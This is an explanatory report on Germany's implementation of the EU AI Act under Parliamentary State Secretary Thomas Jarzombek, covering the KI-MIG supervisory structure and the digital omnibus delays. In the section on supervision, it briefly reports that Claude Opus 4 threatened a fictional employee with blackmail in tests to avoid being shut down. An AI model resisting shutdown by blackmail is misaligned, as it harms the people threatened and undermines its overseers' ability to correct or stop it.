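# Thomas Jarzombek on how Germany should implement the EU AI Act

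## Who is Thomas Jarzombek, and what did Germany have to decide about the AI Act?

Thomas Jarzombek, born in Düsseldorf in 1973, is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU). Since 6 May 2025 he has been Parliamentary State Secretary at the Federal Ministry for Digital and State Modernisation (BMDS, or Digital Ministry), which Chancellor Friedrich Merz's government created that month with Karsten Wildberger as minister. The ministry drafted the KI-MIG, the law that applies the EU's AI Act in Germany. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets rules for artificial intelligence systems according to their risk, and every member state had to name the authorities that enforce it. Germany did so in the KI-MIG, which came into force on 29 July 2026, almost a year after the European deadline.

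Jarzombek speaks for the ministry on digital policy in parliament and at conferences, but he does not head it. Most of what the German government has published on the AI Act is evidence of the ministry's position, not of his own.

### Career and office

Jarzombek came to digital policy from business. He founded an IT service company in 1996, while studying economics, and remained a partner in an IT firm until 2017, according to a profile by the Quadriga Hochschule, a university in Berlin. BMDS's *Thomas Jarzombek*, the ministry's curriculum vitae for him, lists six years on the Düsseldorf city council from 1999, four years in the state parliament of North Rhine-Westphalia, and membership of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, since 2009.

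From 2014 to 2018 he was the digital policy spokesman for the CDU/CSU, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party. He then took on two government posts, as coordinator for aerospace and as the economy ministry's commissioner for the digital economy and start-ups. The Digital Ministry says the first began in 2017 and the second in 2018, but AHK Griechenland's *Thomas Jarzombek*, a profile by the German-Greek chamber of commerce, gives 11 April 2018 and 31 July 2019. Both posts ended in 2021, when the CDU went into opposition, so Jarzombek held no government office for most of the period in which the EU negotiated the AI Act. He was his group's spokesman on education and research, sat on the Bundestag's digital committee and, from 2021, led the digital commission of the Mittelstands- und Wirtschaftsunion, an association of small and medium-sized enterprises close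 to the CDU and CSU.

His present office, Parliamentary State Secretary, is a political one. The chancellor proposes candidates with the agreement of the minister concerned, and the federal president appoints them. The law requires no professional qualification, according to the parliamentary research service's *Nachbesetzung des Amts des Parlamentarischen Staatssekretärs* (2021). The minister decides which tasks to delegate to them, according to BMDS's *Parliamentary State Secretaries*.

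Jarzombek may speak for Wildberger in the cabinet, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat, the chamber of the sixteen federal states (Länder). But he may not cast Wildberger's cabinet vote, which passes to another minister when Wildberger is absent. In that case, the state secretary who is a civil servant normally takes charge of the ministry, although the minister can transfer individual tasks to Jarzombek as parliamentary state secretary. These rules come from *Verfahren bei Entscheidungen der Bundesregierung und des Bundessicherheitsrats* (2022), a paper by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages on how the cabinet reaches decisions.

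Unlike Jarzombek, Wildberger has a cabinet vote and directs the ministry. Their backgrounds also differ. Jarzombek has the parliamentary experience, while Wildberger is a physicist with a doctorate who joined the Boston Consulting Group in 1998, according to the federal government's profile, *Dr. Karsten Wildberger*.

AI policy is part of Jarzombek's area. In a draft organisational chart of June 2025, BMDS (2025) already put him in charge of three directorates-general, covering the government's shared IT platform, digital infrastructure, and digital policy and the economy. He still had all three in May 2026, when BMDS (2026) placed the divisions for artificial intelligence and European digital policy in the last of them. But the civil-servant state secretary, Markus Richter, also covers all three. The letter from Richter to the Chancellery in February 2026 contained corrected pages for the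 cabinet's copy of the AI bill. Jarzombek's political responsibility for AI is documented, but it is much harder to know how much of the bill's wording he shaped.

The evidence for Jarzombek's own views on the AI Act is limited to the little he has said or signed about it. There are three kinds of record, the first of which is parliamentary speech. Parliamentary State Secretaries have long answered most of the oral questions that members put to the government, according to the Bundestag's *Parlamentarische Staatssekretäre* (2022), but they speak for the minister when they do.

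Written answers are a second kind of source and need careful reading. On 16 April 2026, Jarzombek signed a reply to the member of parliament Moritz Heuberger on a matter other than the AI Act. In the covering letter, he says the question was assigned to him to answer (Jarzombek, 2026, *Schriftliche Frage April 2026*). Such a signature shows that he took responsibility for the text, but not that he wrote it or would have put the matter that way himself.

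Interviews and conference appearances come closer to his personal view. Tech Europe's *Thomas Jarzombek* lists him on a panel about how much technological dependency Europe can accept, held on 26 May 2025, within three weeks of his taking office. WeAreDevelopers' speaker profile, *Thomas Jarzombek*, says he is working on ways to speed up the development and adoption of AI in Europe. That fits his career, but the profile is an organiser's publicity text, and people who want faster adoption can hold quite different opinions about the AI Act.

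### What the AI Act requires, and from when

The AI Act regulates AI according to risk. It bans certain practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose that the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring, border control or the administration of justice, or if it is part of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law, as many medical devices do. A third class of systems has transparency duties. A chatbot's provider, for instance, must make sure that people know they are dealing with a machine. The Act places hardly any duties on most other AI systems.

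The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can be used for many tasks and include those behind chatbots. These rules cover the model itself, not just a particular use of it. All providers of these models have transparency and copyright duties. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also manage that risk, which the Act presumes exists if training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a measure of total computation.

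The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, but under its Article 113 the duties were to begin in stages:

| Original date | What began |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose AI models; deadline for member states to name authorities |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, including those on high-risk uses such as hiring |
| 2 August 2027 | Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products |

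The digital omnibus, a later EU package of amendments, changed part of this timetable.

Supervision is divided along the same line between models and systems. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models directly, and national authorities supervise most other AI. An exchange in the Bundestag in July 2025 showed how this limits Germany's role. The AfD, a far-right opposition party, had read that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened a fictional employee with blackmail in tests to avoid being shut down. Its members asked whether the government would legislate against AI models that alter their own code, or impose a moratorium on developing them. The federal government (Bundesregierung, 2025) pointed to the AI Act and the AI Office, and replied that it planned no national rules for AI models. The Digital Ministry sent this answer on the government's behalf, so it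 records the official position rather than Jarzombek's own.

### What remained for Germany to decide

An EU regulation applies in every member state without a national law to put it into effect. A German statute therefore cannot soften the requirements for a hiring tool, move a medical device out of the high-risk class or postpone a deadline. Wildberger and Jarzombek could pursue such changes only in Brussels, where they needed other governments and the European Parliament to agree.

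The national law was narrower in scope. The Bundesregierung's *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026), the bill sent to the Bundestag in March 2026, names the competent authorities, regulates fines and provides for measures to promote innovation. One of these is the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company can develop and test a system with an authority's guidance. The government put the bill's compliance costs for business at zero, reasoning that every duty already followed from the regulation. That is correct as legal accounting, but it leaves out the practical burden of dealing with whichever authorities the law names.

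The AI Act requires at least one market surveillance authority, which checks products on the market and can order corrections or withdrawals, and at least one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that test products before sale. The authorities must be independent and have adequate money and staff, and one market surveillance authority must be the single point of contact. Beyond that, Germany could concentrate the work in one agency or spread it across existing regulators. This was also a constitutional question, because the states (Länder) run much of the existing market surveillance and the German constitution in principle forbids mixing federal and state administration.

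### The position in 2025

The CDU/CSU took an interest in these choices before it returned to power. In the summer of 2024 its parliamentary group put thirty questions to Olaf Scholz's government, a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats. The group asked how the government would keep the supervisory structure as lean as possible, give companies an efficient "one-stop shop", and prevent federal and state authorities from duplicating each other's work. It also asked whether a single state authority might supervise one sector for the whole country. In the preamble it argued that the supervisory structure would largely determine whether German companies could compete internationally in AI. Jarzombek belonged to the group, but the paper, Bundesregierung's *Nationale Umsetzung des AI Act in Deutschland* (2024), does not name the members behind the questions, so they show only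 the group's position.

The Scholz government gave few details. It said it wanted an efficient structure that was friendly to business and innovation and made sensible use of scarce resources, but its ministries were still negotiating and it could not yet describe the result. It answered seventeen of the thirty questions only by referring back to that statement. It did say that the cabinet would take up a bill in the first quarter of 2025.

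The economy and justice ministries (BMWK and BMJ) got only as far as drafting a law, the *Gesetz zur Durchführung der KI-Verordnung*. It would have made the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator of telecoms, energy, post and railways, the default market surveillance authority. Authorities that already checked regulated products would also have checked the AI in them, and financial supervisors would have overseen AI in financial services. The draft also included an independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur for especially sensitive uses of AI, a coordination centre, a complaints office and a regulatory sandbox.

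The draft already named the Bundesnetzagentur as the central authority before Jarzombek took office, which met at least part of the CDU/CSU's demands. The two ministries estimated that the agency would need 99.7 posts for its specialist tasks by 2027, about three times the 33.2 in the bill of March 2026. They had not agreed how to share the cost, and the draft still gave the ratio as "x:y". A bracketed note marked the figures for other authorities, the Länder and the municipalities as missing.

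The Scholz coalition collapsed in November 2024, and the draft never became a government bill. When the new government took office on 6 May 2025, it had 88 days until the deadline for naming authorities. Responsibility for the AI Act also moved from the economy and justice ministries to a new ministry that was still being set up. In its answer to the AfD on 21 July, the government said that ministries were still discussing the implementing law, and the deadline passed on 2 August.

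The new coalition had ambitious plans for AI, many of them for the state's own use. In their 2025 agreement, the CDU, CSU and Social Democrats promised to use AI to make the administration more efficient and to strengthen the tax authorities. They also wanted to allow AI in the courts and let security agencies use it to analyse data for certain purposes. The opposition party Die Linke listed these plans in a question that the Bundesregierung (2025) answered in November, and pointed out that there was no bill on supervision and no money for it in the draft 2026 budget. The party had a point, because policing and justice are among the areas where the AI Act places high-risk uses, and the government had not yet named a supervisor for them.

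Science Media Center, a German information service for journalists, dates the new ministry's draft to autumn 2025. The cabinet papers followed in February 2026, and the bill reached the Bundestag on 9 March, seven months after the August 2025 deadline. A change of government explains why Germany missed the deadline, but it explains the later delay less well, because the new ministry could start from a largely worked-out draft.

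Austria was also late in naming its authorities. In April 2026 members of its parliament asked the chancellor why, a question reproduced in his official reply (Stocker, 2026). The AI Act's duties took effect whether or not an authority existed to explain them, as DIHK (2026), the national organisation of the German chambers of commerce, complained that same month. It warned that businesses preparing for the high-risk rules had nobody to put their questions to, and that late approval of testing bodies could delay the certificates some products need. DIHK was describing a risk and did not count actual delays, and the main high-risk duties had not yet begun. But companies were supposed to be preparing for them in those months, and had to do so without knowing which authority would later judge the result.

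## Who should supervise AI in Germany?

The Digital Ministry assigned AI supervision to existing authorities rather than a new agency. The Bundesnetzagentur is responsible for every AI system that no other authority covers, while banks, medical devices and several other fields keep their existing regulators. Companies therefore mostly deal with offices they know. But Germany now has many AI supervisors, and critics doubt they will all apply the AI Act the same way.

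This was the ministry's choice. The main documents on the law's passage do not record what Jarzombek himself thought of it.

### Who supervises what

The answer depends on what an AI system does and who uses it. These examples follow the final text of the KI-MIG, which the Bundesregierung published on 28 July 2026:

| AI system | Market surveillance authority |
|---|---|
| Hiring tool in a private company | Bundesnetzagentur |
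| Credit scoring at a bank | BaFin, the federal financial regulator |
| AI in a medical device or a toy | The authority that already checks the product |
| Face recognition for the federal police | Independent chamber within the Bundesnetzagentur |
| Any system that a state's police or a municipality uses | An authority under state law |
| AI that a broadcaster uses for journalism | An authority under state law |

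BaFin is responsible only for AI with a direct connection to a regulated financial activity. A bank that uses AI to assess borrowers and to select job applicants therefore has two supervisors. The Bundesrat objected that banks would constantly have to ask which authority supervised a system, and named risk management as an unclear case. The government replied that the answer would be obvious in the great majority of cases, and that BaFin should not have to become an expert on recruitment. The Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026) contains both positions. The government's examples, credit scoring and hiring, are easy to classify. About borderline cases, it said only that they would probably be settled quickly in practice.

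The law is more lenient towards public bodies than towards companies. No authority can fine public bodies for breaking the AI Act. If the Bundesnetzagentur suspects that a federal tax authority is breaking the rules in its tax work, it needs the finance ministry's agreement before it can enforce the rules. If the ministry does not agree by a deadline the Bundesnetzagentur sets, the ministry takes over the case.

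### Why the ministry did not create a new agency

The ministry mainly argued that many products already had a supervisor. A maker of medical devices already has to satisfy a market surveillance authority, and a separate AI authority would have added a second. In its reply to the Bundesrat, the government added that nobody can judge the risk of an AI system separately from the machine or toy that contains it. It also said that the industries concerned had widely asked to keep their existing contacts.

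The ministry considered a single authority for all AI systems, possibly based on a treaty with the Länder. The Bundesregierung rejected this in the bill's explanatory notes, mainly because the process could not be finished before the European deadline. That argument was weak by March 2026, when the deadline had long passed. But a treaty would have delayed the law further, and companies were waiting to learn who would supervise them. The ministry also rejected supervision by the Länder alone because it considered uniform application necessary for legal certainty.

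The Federal Commissioner for Data Protection was another candidate. The AI Act requires an especially independent supervisor for high-risk AI in policing, migration, justice and elections, and it names data protection authorities as one option. The ministry feared that splitting supervision between authorities would blur responsibilities and make them compete for scarce AI specialists. It also expected data protection authorities to interpret the Act differently, because they focus on fundamental rights and have no experience regulating products.

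The worries about blurred responsibilities and scarce specialists apply equally to the ministry's own model, which divides the work among product regulators, BaFin and the sixteen Länder. Experience with product regulation is a better reason, but it matters more for medical devices than for police software, where the main danger is to fundamental rights.

### The Bundesnetzagentur's new tasks

The law creates a coordination and competence centre (KoKIVO) at the Bundesnetzagentur. The centre helps other authorities with complex decisions when they ask, offers training and works towards common answers to legal questions that arise in every sector. But it cannot tell another authority what to decide, so if it disagrees with a state's product regulator about what the AI Act requires of a device, the regulator's view prevails.

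The government explained this limit by citing the constitutional ban on mixing federal and state administration. The ban is a reason for the centre not to bind the Länder, but it does not explain why the centre cannot bind BaFin, a federal authority.

The Bundesnetzagentur also runs a central complaints office, where anyone can report a breach of the AI Act without knowing which authority is responsible. The office forwards the complaint to the right authority and tells the sender which one it is. The law sets no time limit for dealing with complaints, and the governing parties and the AfD voted down a Green motion that asked for one.

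The law gives companies limited individual help, despite the promise in its title to promote innovation. The agency must give companies general information and guidance, especially if they are small or new. But it must advise on whether a particular system counts as high-risk only if a public body asks and the responsible ministry has already agreed to bear the cost. This is a real gap for a company that cannot tell which class its product belongs to.

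The Bundesnetzagentur has to run at least one regulatory sandbox, and other authorities may set up their own. Universities, research institutes and their spin-offs have priority access, as small companies and start-ups already do under the AI Act. The ministry's cost estimate covers only regulatory guidance, not computing power or data. The Bundesrat warned that this would make it considerably harder to develop, train and test systems in the sandbox. The government answered that it had budgeted for what the agency needed, and that Länder wanting their own sandboxes would have to pay for them.

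A company can also test a high-risk system under real conditions outside a sandbox before putting it on the market. It must first send its plan to the responsible authority, which has to approve the test if the plan meets the AI Act's conditions. If the company hears nothing within 30 days, the test counts as approved. This rule protects companies from a slow authority, but a test can then go ahead without the authority having checked the plan. Approval of a test does not allow the company to sell the system.

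How often that happens will depend on staff. The bill estimated that the Bundesnetzagentur needed 43 posts, 9.8 of them for administration and other support. The agency's total costs would be around €13.5 million a year until 2028. The bill also planned specialist posts at other federal bodies:

| Federal body | Posts |
|---|---|
| Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) | 13 |
| Central Office for Information Technology in the Security Sector | 8 |
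| Federal Institute for Occupational Safety and Health | 5 |
| Federal Commissioner for Data Protection | 4.6 |

These are estimates, and the final law contains no staff figures. The government called the estimates uncertain because the authorities had little comparable experience, and said it might have to adjust them later.

### From draft to law

The ministry's draft dates from 11 September 2025. The cabinet adopted the bill on 11 February 2026, and the government sent it to the Bundesrat two days later as especially urgent. The Bundestag first debated it on 20 March, when Wildberger spoke, and passed it on 11 June. According to the voting list of the Hamburger Senat (2026), the law was the first item on the Bundesrat's agenda on 10 July. Wildberger, the chancellor and the federal president signed it, and it came into force on 29 July.

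The Bundestag's digital committee considered the bill on 10 June. The CDU/CSU and the Social Democrats (SPD) voted for it, the AfD and the Greens voted against, and Die Linke abstained, according to the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung* (2026). Neither that report nor the government's reply to the Bundesrat quotes Jarzombek. The official minutes of the plenary session (Bundestag, 2026) record that the law passed, but not how the parties voted or who spoke.

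The AfD and the Greens opposed the bill for nearly opposite reasons. The AfD complained of a bloated bureaucracy with 43 new posts at the Bundesnetzagentur and €49 million a year in extra administrative costs. The Greens thought the supervisors were too weak and lacked resources, and wanted enough posts in place soon after the law took effect.

The governing parties made several changes in committee:

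- The coordination centre can now offer training and non-binding recommendations for inspections on its own initiative. In the government's bill, it mainly responded to requests.
- A new committee of federal and state authorities will discuss concrete cases, although its conclusions bind nobody.
- The Bundesnetzagentur must publish a list of the responsible authorities and their contact details.
- The 30-day rule also covers AI in certain regulated products, in line with the digital omnibus.
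- The Bundesnetzagentur keeps a non-public register of high-risk AI in critical infrastructure.
- The government must review the whole structure after 18 months and again after three years.

In a separate resolution, the Bundestag called for regular checks on how useful the Bundesnetzagentur's advice is, using indicators the agency must develop. The resolution also kept the "one-stop shop" as an aim to pursue within the federal system. The CDU/CSU had asked for one in opposition, but its own government's law had not fully established one.

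Industry welcomed the result. In Bitkom's *Deutsche Umsetzung des AI Acts kommt* (2026), Susanne Dehmel, a member of the digital association's management, said that companies would gain legal certainty because they would now know who was responsible for what. The law can provide that clarity, which is useful, but companies still won't know what the responsible office will decide.

### The objections of the Länder

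The Länder wanted the federal government to take over more of the work. In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat asked for the Bundesnetzagentur to also supervise AI in regulated products, which it said the AI Act allows. It warned of duplicate structures and argued that the principle of one authority for each product was wrong in this case. The government refused on practical grounds, citing expertise and familiar contacts, and did not claim that the constitution prevented the change.

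The Bundesrat feared that many separate authorities would reach different conclusions about the same police software, and that delays could endanger public security. The federal government shared some of this concern and recommended close coordination. But it had serious constitutional doubts about letting a federal authority supervise AI in the Länder's own public bodies, even for a transitional twelve months.

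To get around the problem, the Bundesrat proposed allowing individual Länder to transfer the task to the Bundesnetzagentur by treaty. It pointed out that the chancellor and the heads of the state governments had agreed in December 2025 to pool such work and had named the AI Act as a suitable case. The government promised to examine the idea, but the final law contains no such clause.

For example, one state develops tax software and all the others use it, so up to sixteen authorities could end up assessing the same system. The Bundesrat wanted the authority in the state that developed the software to decide for all of them. The government said it would examine this proposal too, but the final law again does not include it.

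The government and the Bundesrat also disagreed about the law's cost. Of the €49 million a year it was expected to cost public administration, €33.1 million would fall on the Länder and municipalities. The government put their one-off costs at €28,000 in total. The Bundesrat said that this was unrealistic and that the deadlines for the cost survey had been too short for reliable estimates. The government replied that it had surveyed Länder responsible for 76.5% of all state market surveillance and saw no concrete sign of an error. But €28,000 comes to €1,750 per state, which is hard to reconcile with setting up new supervisory offices.

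The government also declined to reimburse the Länder, because under the constitution each level of government pays for its own tasks.

### Is the chamber independent enough?

The independent chamber (UKIM) supervises high-risk AI in the areas where the state has the most power over people, including law enforcement, border control and the courts. Its three members are the president of the Bundesnetzagentur, who chairs it, and the agency's two vice-presidents. In this role, they may not take instructions from anyone. Staff answer only to the members while working for the chamber.

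However, the people who run the chamber also run the rest of the agency, where the Digital Ministry supervises the AI work. For these sensitive uses, the AI Act requires supervision by either a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions under Articles 41 to 44 of the EU directive on data protection in law enforcement. The Bundesrat doubted that the chamber met these conditions. It asked the government to consider involving the data protection authorities, and warned that the European Commission could otherwise bring proceedings against Germany. Die Linke said it did not support the bill because of the overlap in leadership. The Greens wanted a separate independent body, similar to the one that enforces the EU's rules for online platforms in Germany.

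The government answered that it had examined the question thoroughly and that the chamber met the conditions, but it did not explain its legal reasoning. According to the bill's notes, the ministry also considered making the whole agency independent or creating an independent department within it. The ministry chose a chamber because the agency already used similar bodies for its regulatory decisions, and judged this the best balance between legal requirements and practicality. The ban on instructions is a real protection, but it does not remove the overlap critics object to.

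Other supervisors must still involve the data protection authorities in cases that concern data protection, and these authorities assess the use of personal data in the sandbox. The Greens proposed in a motion that they also issue binding guidelines on data protection questions, but the committee rejected it.

The ten experts at the committee's hearing on 23 March included Louisa Specht-Riemenschneider, the Federal Commissioner for Data Protection, and Klaus Müller, the president of the Bundesnetzagentur and therefore the chamber's prospective chair. The committee's report refers readers to a recording for what they said. The Greens complained afterwards that the governing parties' amendments had adopted too little of the experts' advice.

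No official account of how the new system works has been published yet. The chamber must send the Bundestag its report covering 2026 by 31 March 2027. The government's first review is due by the end of January 2028. Its second, which must also consider the views of companies and consumer groups, is due by the end of July 2029.

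## Should the AI Act be delayed and simplified to give companies legal certainty?

The KI-MIG could not change the AI Act's requirements or their start dates, so the German government sought changes in Brussels and got much of what it wanted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the part of the digital omnibus that amends the AI Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the main high-risk duties would have begun. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. But the EU kept the fundamental rights impact assessment, which Germany had wanted to abolish.

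The main argument for the delay was legal certainty, meaning that companies should not have to follow rules before they can find out what the rules require. Wildberger, the Digital Ministry and the government as a whole pressed for more time. Their statements do not show what Jarzombek himself thought of the delay.

### Why late standards were a problem

The AI Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, providers of high-risk systems must use suitable training data and reach an appropriate level of accuracy, but the Act does not quantify either. Harmonised standards are meant to supply the technical detail. If a company follows them, authorities presume that its product meets the corresponding requirements. A company may comply without them, but it must then work out for itself what the Act requires, and an authority may later disagree.

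The standards were late. If the duties had begun on schedule, companies would have had to design, test and document their systems before learning the recognised way to do so, and some might have had to do the work twice. Bitkom's *AI Act Simplification* (June 2025) described the development of standards as slower and more complex than expected. It added that manufacturers did not know whether the new AI standards would fit with those that already covered their products.

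This was more serious for some products than for others. A provider of hiring software assesses its own compliance, because biometric systems are currently the only listed sensitive use that can require an outside test. Without standards, the provider faces more legal risk but can still sell its software.

The case for delay was stronger for some product manufacturers than for makers of hiring software. Certain product laws let these manufacturers skip testing by an outside body if they follow harmonised standards. Once a product contains high-risk AI, they keep that option only if they also follow harmonised standards for the AI requirements, or specifications that the Commission issues as a substitute. If neither exists, they need an outside testing body, which must first get approval itself.

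### What Germany asked for

On 27 May 2025, weeks after Wildberger took office, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2025) reported that the minister wanted more time for companies and considered some of the Act's provisions outdated. In June, at a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Luxembourg, he said Germany was open to longer deadlines because the standards were late, according to heise online's *AI Regulation*. Others at the meeting went further, with the Czech deputy industry minister proposing to postpone parts of the Act by two years and Denmark's digital minister calling for a general moratorium on new digital rules.

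In autumn 2025, the Digital Ministry's main demands on the AI Act became the position of the whole German coalition. Bertuzzi (2025), in *German digital ministry asks for significant softening, delays of EU AI Act*, reported on 29 October that a draft paper by the ministry called for a one-year delay, lighter duties for smaller companies and the removal of the fundamental rights impact assessment. A day later, Table.Media's *Digital omnibus* (2025) attributed a position paper to the German government. According to heise online's *Federal government wants to massively revise EU AI rules*, the government sent more than ten pages to the Commission and the other member states after weeks of internal negotiations.

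The request to delete the fundamental rights impact assessment was especially contentious. Article 27 of the AI Act requires this assessment from certain users of high-risk systems. Before first using a system, they must consider whom it will affect, how it could harm those people, who will oversee it and what to do if something goes wrong, and they must report the result to the market surveillance authority. The duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI to assess creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A city that ranks job applicants with AI must therefore carry out the assessment, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

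In a later reply to the Bundesrat, the Bundesregierung confirmed that it had asked for the deletion in October 2025. It considered the data protection impact assessment under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sufficient, and said that the European Parliament took essentially the same view. The two assessments overlap, since both deal with risks to people's rights. But the GDPR assessment starts from the processing of personal data, and organisations do not routinely have to report the result to an authority.

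The government also wanted to extend a concession that lets microenterprises meet parts of just one duty, the quality management system, in a simpler way. Microenterprises have fewer than 10 employees and less than €2 million in annual turnover, and the extension would cover all companies with up to 249 employees and €50 million in turnover. heise online overstated the effect when it warned that 99% of companies in the EU would then be exempt from many of the Act's duties.

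Wildberger also made an argument that did not depend on the late standards. *France and Germany support simplification push for digital rules* (Armangau and Genovese, 2025) reports that the minister backed a delay at a summit in Berlin on 18 November 2025 and favoured a "learn-by-mistakes" approach. Wildberger argued that Europe should "first build the products" and then make sure that they are safe, rather than try to rule out every risk in advance. This argument is separate from legal certainty, because finished standards would tell companies what to do but would not answer the objection that the rules apply too early in a product's life.

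In *Rede des Bundesministers für Digitales und Staatsmodernisierung*, a speech to the Bundestag on 20 March 2026, Wildberger (2026) described a Munich founder whose AI made production processes up to 20% more efficient. Her first customer was in the United States, which Wildberger attributed to a faster legal framework and easier implementation there. The story is weak evidence against the AI Act. The main high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so they cannot have blocked a sale in Germany, although customers may have hesitated because of upcoming rules.

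### What the EU adopted

The European Parliament and the member states reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, wrote that it weakens the rules for industry, delays them considerably, and adds a ban on AI applications for making sexualised deepfakes. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June and the Council followed on 29 June.

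The final law gave Germany some of its requests in full, some in part and others not at all:

| German request | Digital omnibus as adopted |
|---|---|
| One-year delay for high-risk systems | 16 months for listed uses such as hiring; 12 months for regulated products |
| No fundamental rights impact assessment | Assessment stays, but users may refer to or reuse parts of their data protection assessment |
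| Simpler quality management for all small and medium-sized companies | Granted, unless the company has partner or linked enterprises |
| Existing testing bodies may assess AI | Granted on conditions; they must apply for approval under the AI Act by 28 January 2028 |
| Research exemption to include real-world use | Not granted |
| New criteria for general-purpose models with systemic risk | Not granted |

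The compromise on the rights assessment removes much of the duplicate paperwork and keeps the questions that data protection law may not cover. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the research exemption still does not cover real-world tests. But companies may now test high-risk AI in products such as medical devices under real conditions before sale, subject to safeguards that previously applied only to tests of the listed uses.

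The European Union removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. A manufacturer of industrial robots will therefore find its AI duties in the law it already uses, but they should protect people as well as the AI Act's requirements would. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, manufacturers can use those written for the AI Act.

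Bitkom had wanted the same solution for the whole group of product laws. Eleven of them, including those on medical devices and toys, stay under the AI Act. For these products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 which AI Act requirements it can limit because product law already gives equal protection. It must also publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how to combine the two sets of rules.

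Some products are no longer classed as high-risk. AI used only for convenience, performance optimisation or non-safety quality control does not count as a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Companies must still help their staff learn about AI, but they do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized also get simplified documentation and lower maximum fines.

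The omnibus relaxed some rules but also added a ban, applying from 2 December 2026, on AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose and those that lack adequate safeguards and foreseeably produce such material.

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company in Cologne sells software that reads applications and ranks the candidates. It also has a chatbot that answers applicants' questions and drafts letters to them. The company is the "provider" and the employers who use the software are "deployers". The omnibus changed only some of their dates:

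| Duty | Before the omnibus | After the omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid banned practices | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Support staff's knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Same date, but a softer duty since 27 July 2026 |
| Tell applicants that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Mark AI-generated text as such | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 if the software was on the market before 2 August 2026 |
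| Provider: manage risks, check data, document the system, enable human oversight | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Employer: oversee the system and tell applicants about its use | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |

The law firm COBALT stressed that the transparency duties still began in August 2026, and National Law Review called it a mistake to regard the omnibus as a broad pause. For this company, though, the ranking is the sensitive part, and nearly all the duties specific to it now start 16 months later.

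The company can use the time to look for discrimination. The omnibus lets providers and employers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias and other data would not be enough. They must protect the data, keep it from third parties and delete it afterwards.

The company now knows when its duties begin, but not whether the standards and guidance will be ready by then. The omnibus says that the Commission should have them in place in good time, but it does not postpone the duties again if they are late. Guidance on how to monitor a system after sale is due only on 2 September 2027, three months before the duties begin.

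Updates are another difficulty. If the software is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Software companies update their products constantly, and the omnibus gives no test for when an update is significant. If the software is intended for public authorities, it must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not its design changes.

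Which authority supervises the company also depends on how it built its product. The Bundesnetzagentur normally supervises hiring tools. But if the company, or another firm in the same group, also developed the general-purpose model behind the software, the Commission's AI Office supervises the company as provider, while national authorities still supervise the employers who buy the software. If the company believes that its software poses no significant risk and is not high-risk, it must still document its reasons and register the system, though the omnibus shortened the registration form.

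### Was the delay justified?

Critics feared that people would lose protection. The DCV, Germany's Caritas association, argued that the high-risk rules mattered to welfare organisations and their often vulnerable clients. It wanted politicians to speed up the standards instead of moving the deadlines. Armangau and Genovese reported that three NGOs had told the Commission its plans for AI and data protection went "far beyond mere simplification". A motion in the Bundestag called any loosening of the AI Act a massive step backwards. In March 2026, Bundesrat committees supported the aim of making Europe more competitive, but recommended that adequate consumer protection accompany it and asked for an assessment of the omnibus's effects.

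The EU replied that the changes would ease compliance without reducing protection. Most of the requirements would still protect applicants as much as originally planned, but applicants will have less protection until those requirements apply. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still protect someone whom software wrongly ranks last. But that person may struggle to prove discrimination without the testing and documentation that the AI Act would have required from August 2026.

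The rule for existing systems makes the loss last longer than 16 months. The Act already exempted products that were on the market before the high-risk duties began. By moving the date, the omnibus extended this exemption to hiring tools launched during the extra 16 months. If only private employers use these tools and they never change significantly, they may never have to comply. The exemption also gives providers a reason to launch before December 2027.

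The DCV's alternative was sensible in 2025, but by the spring of 2026 it was probably too late to finish the standards and give companies time to apply them by August. The association's fallback was a single fixed date for all high-risk systems, no later than 2 October 2027. The EU's date for hiring tools is only two months after that, and its date for regulated products is ten months after it.

The delay also created uncertainty. In March 2026, Kilian (2026), writing for the AI industry association KI Bundesverband, described considerable uncertainty among European technology companies about how to implement the Act. The high-risk duties were less than five months away, and the EU had not yet agreed to postpone them. Until companies learned in July that they could wait, careful ones had to prepare for the August deadline and spent money that slower competitors could keep.

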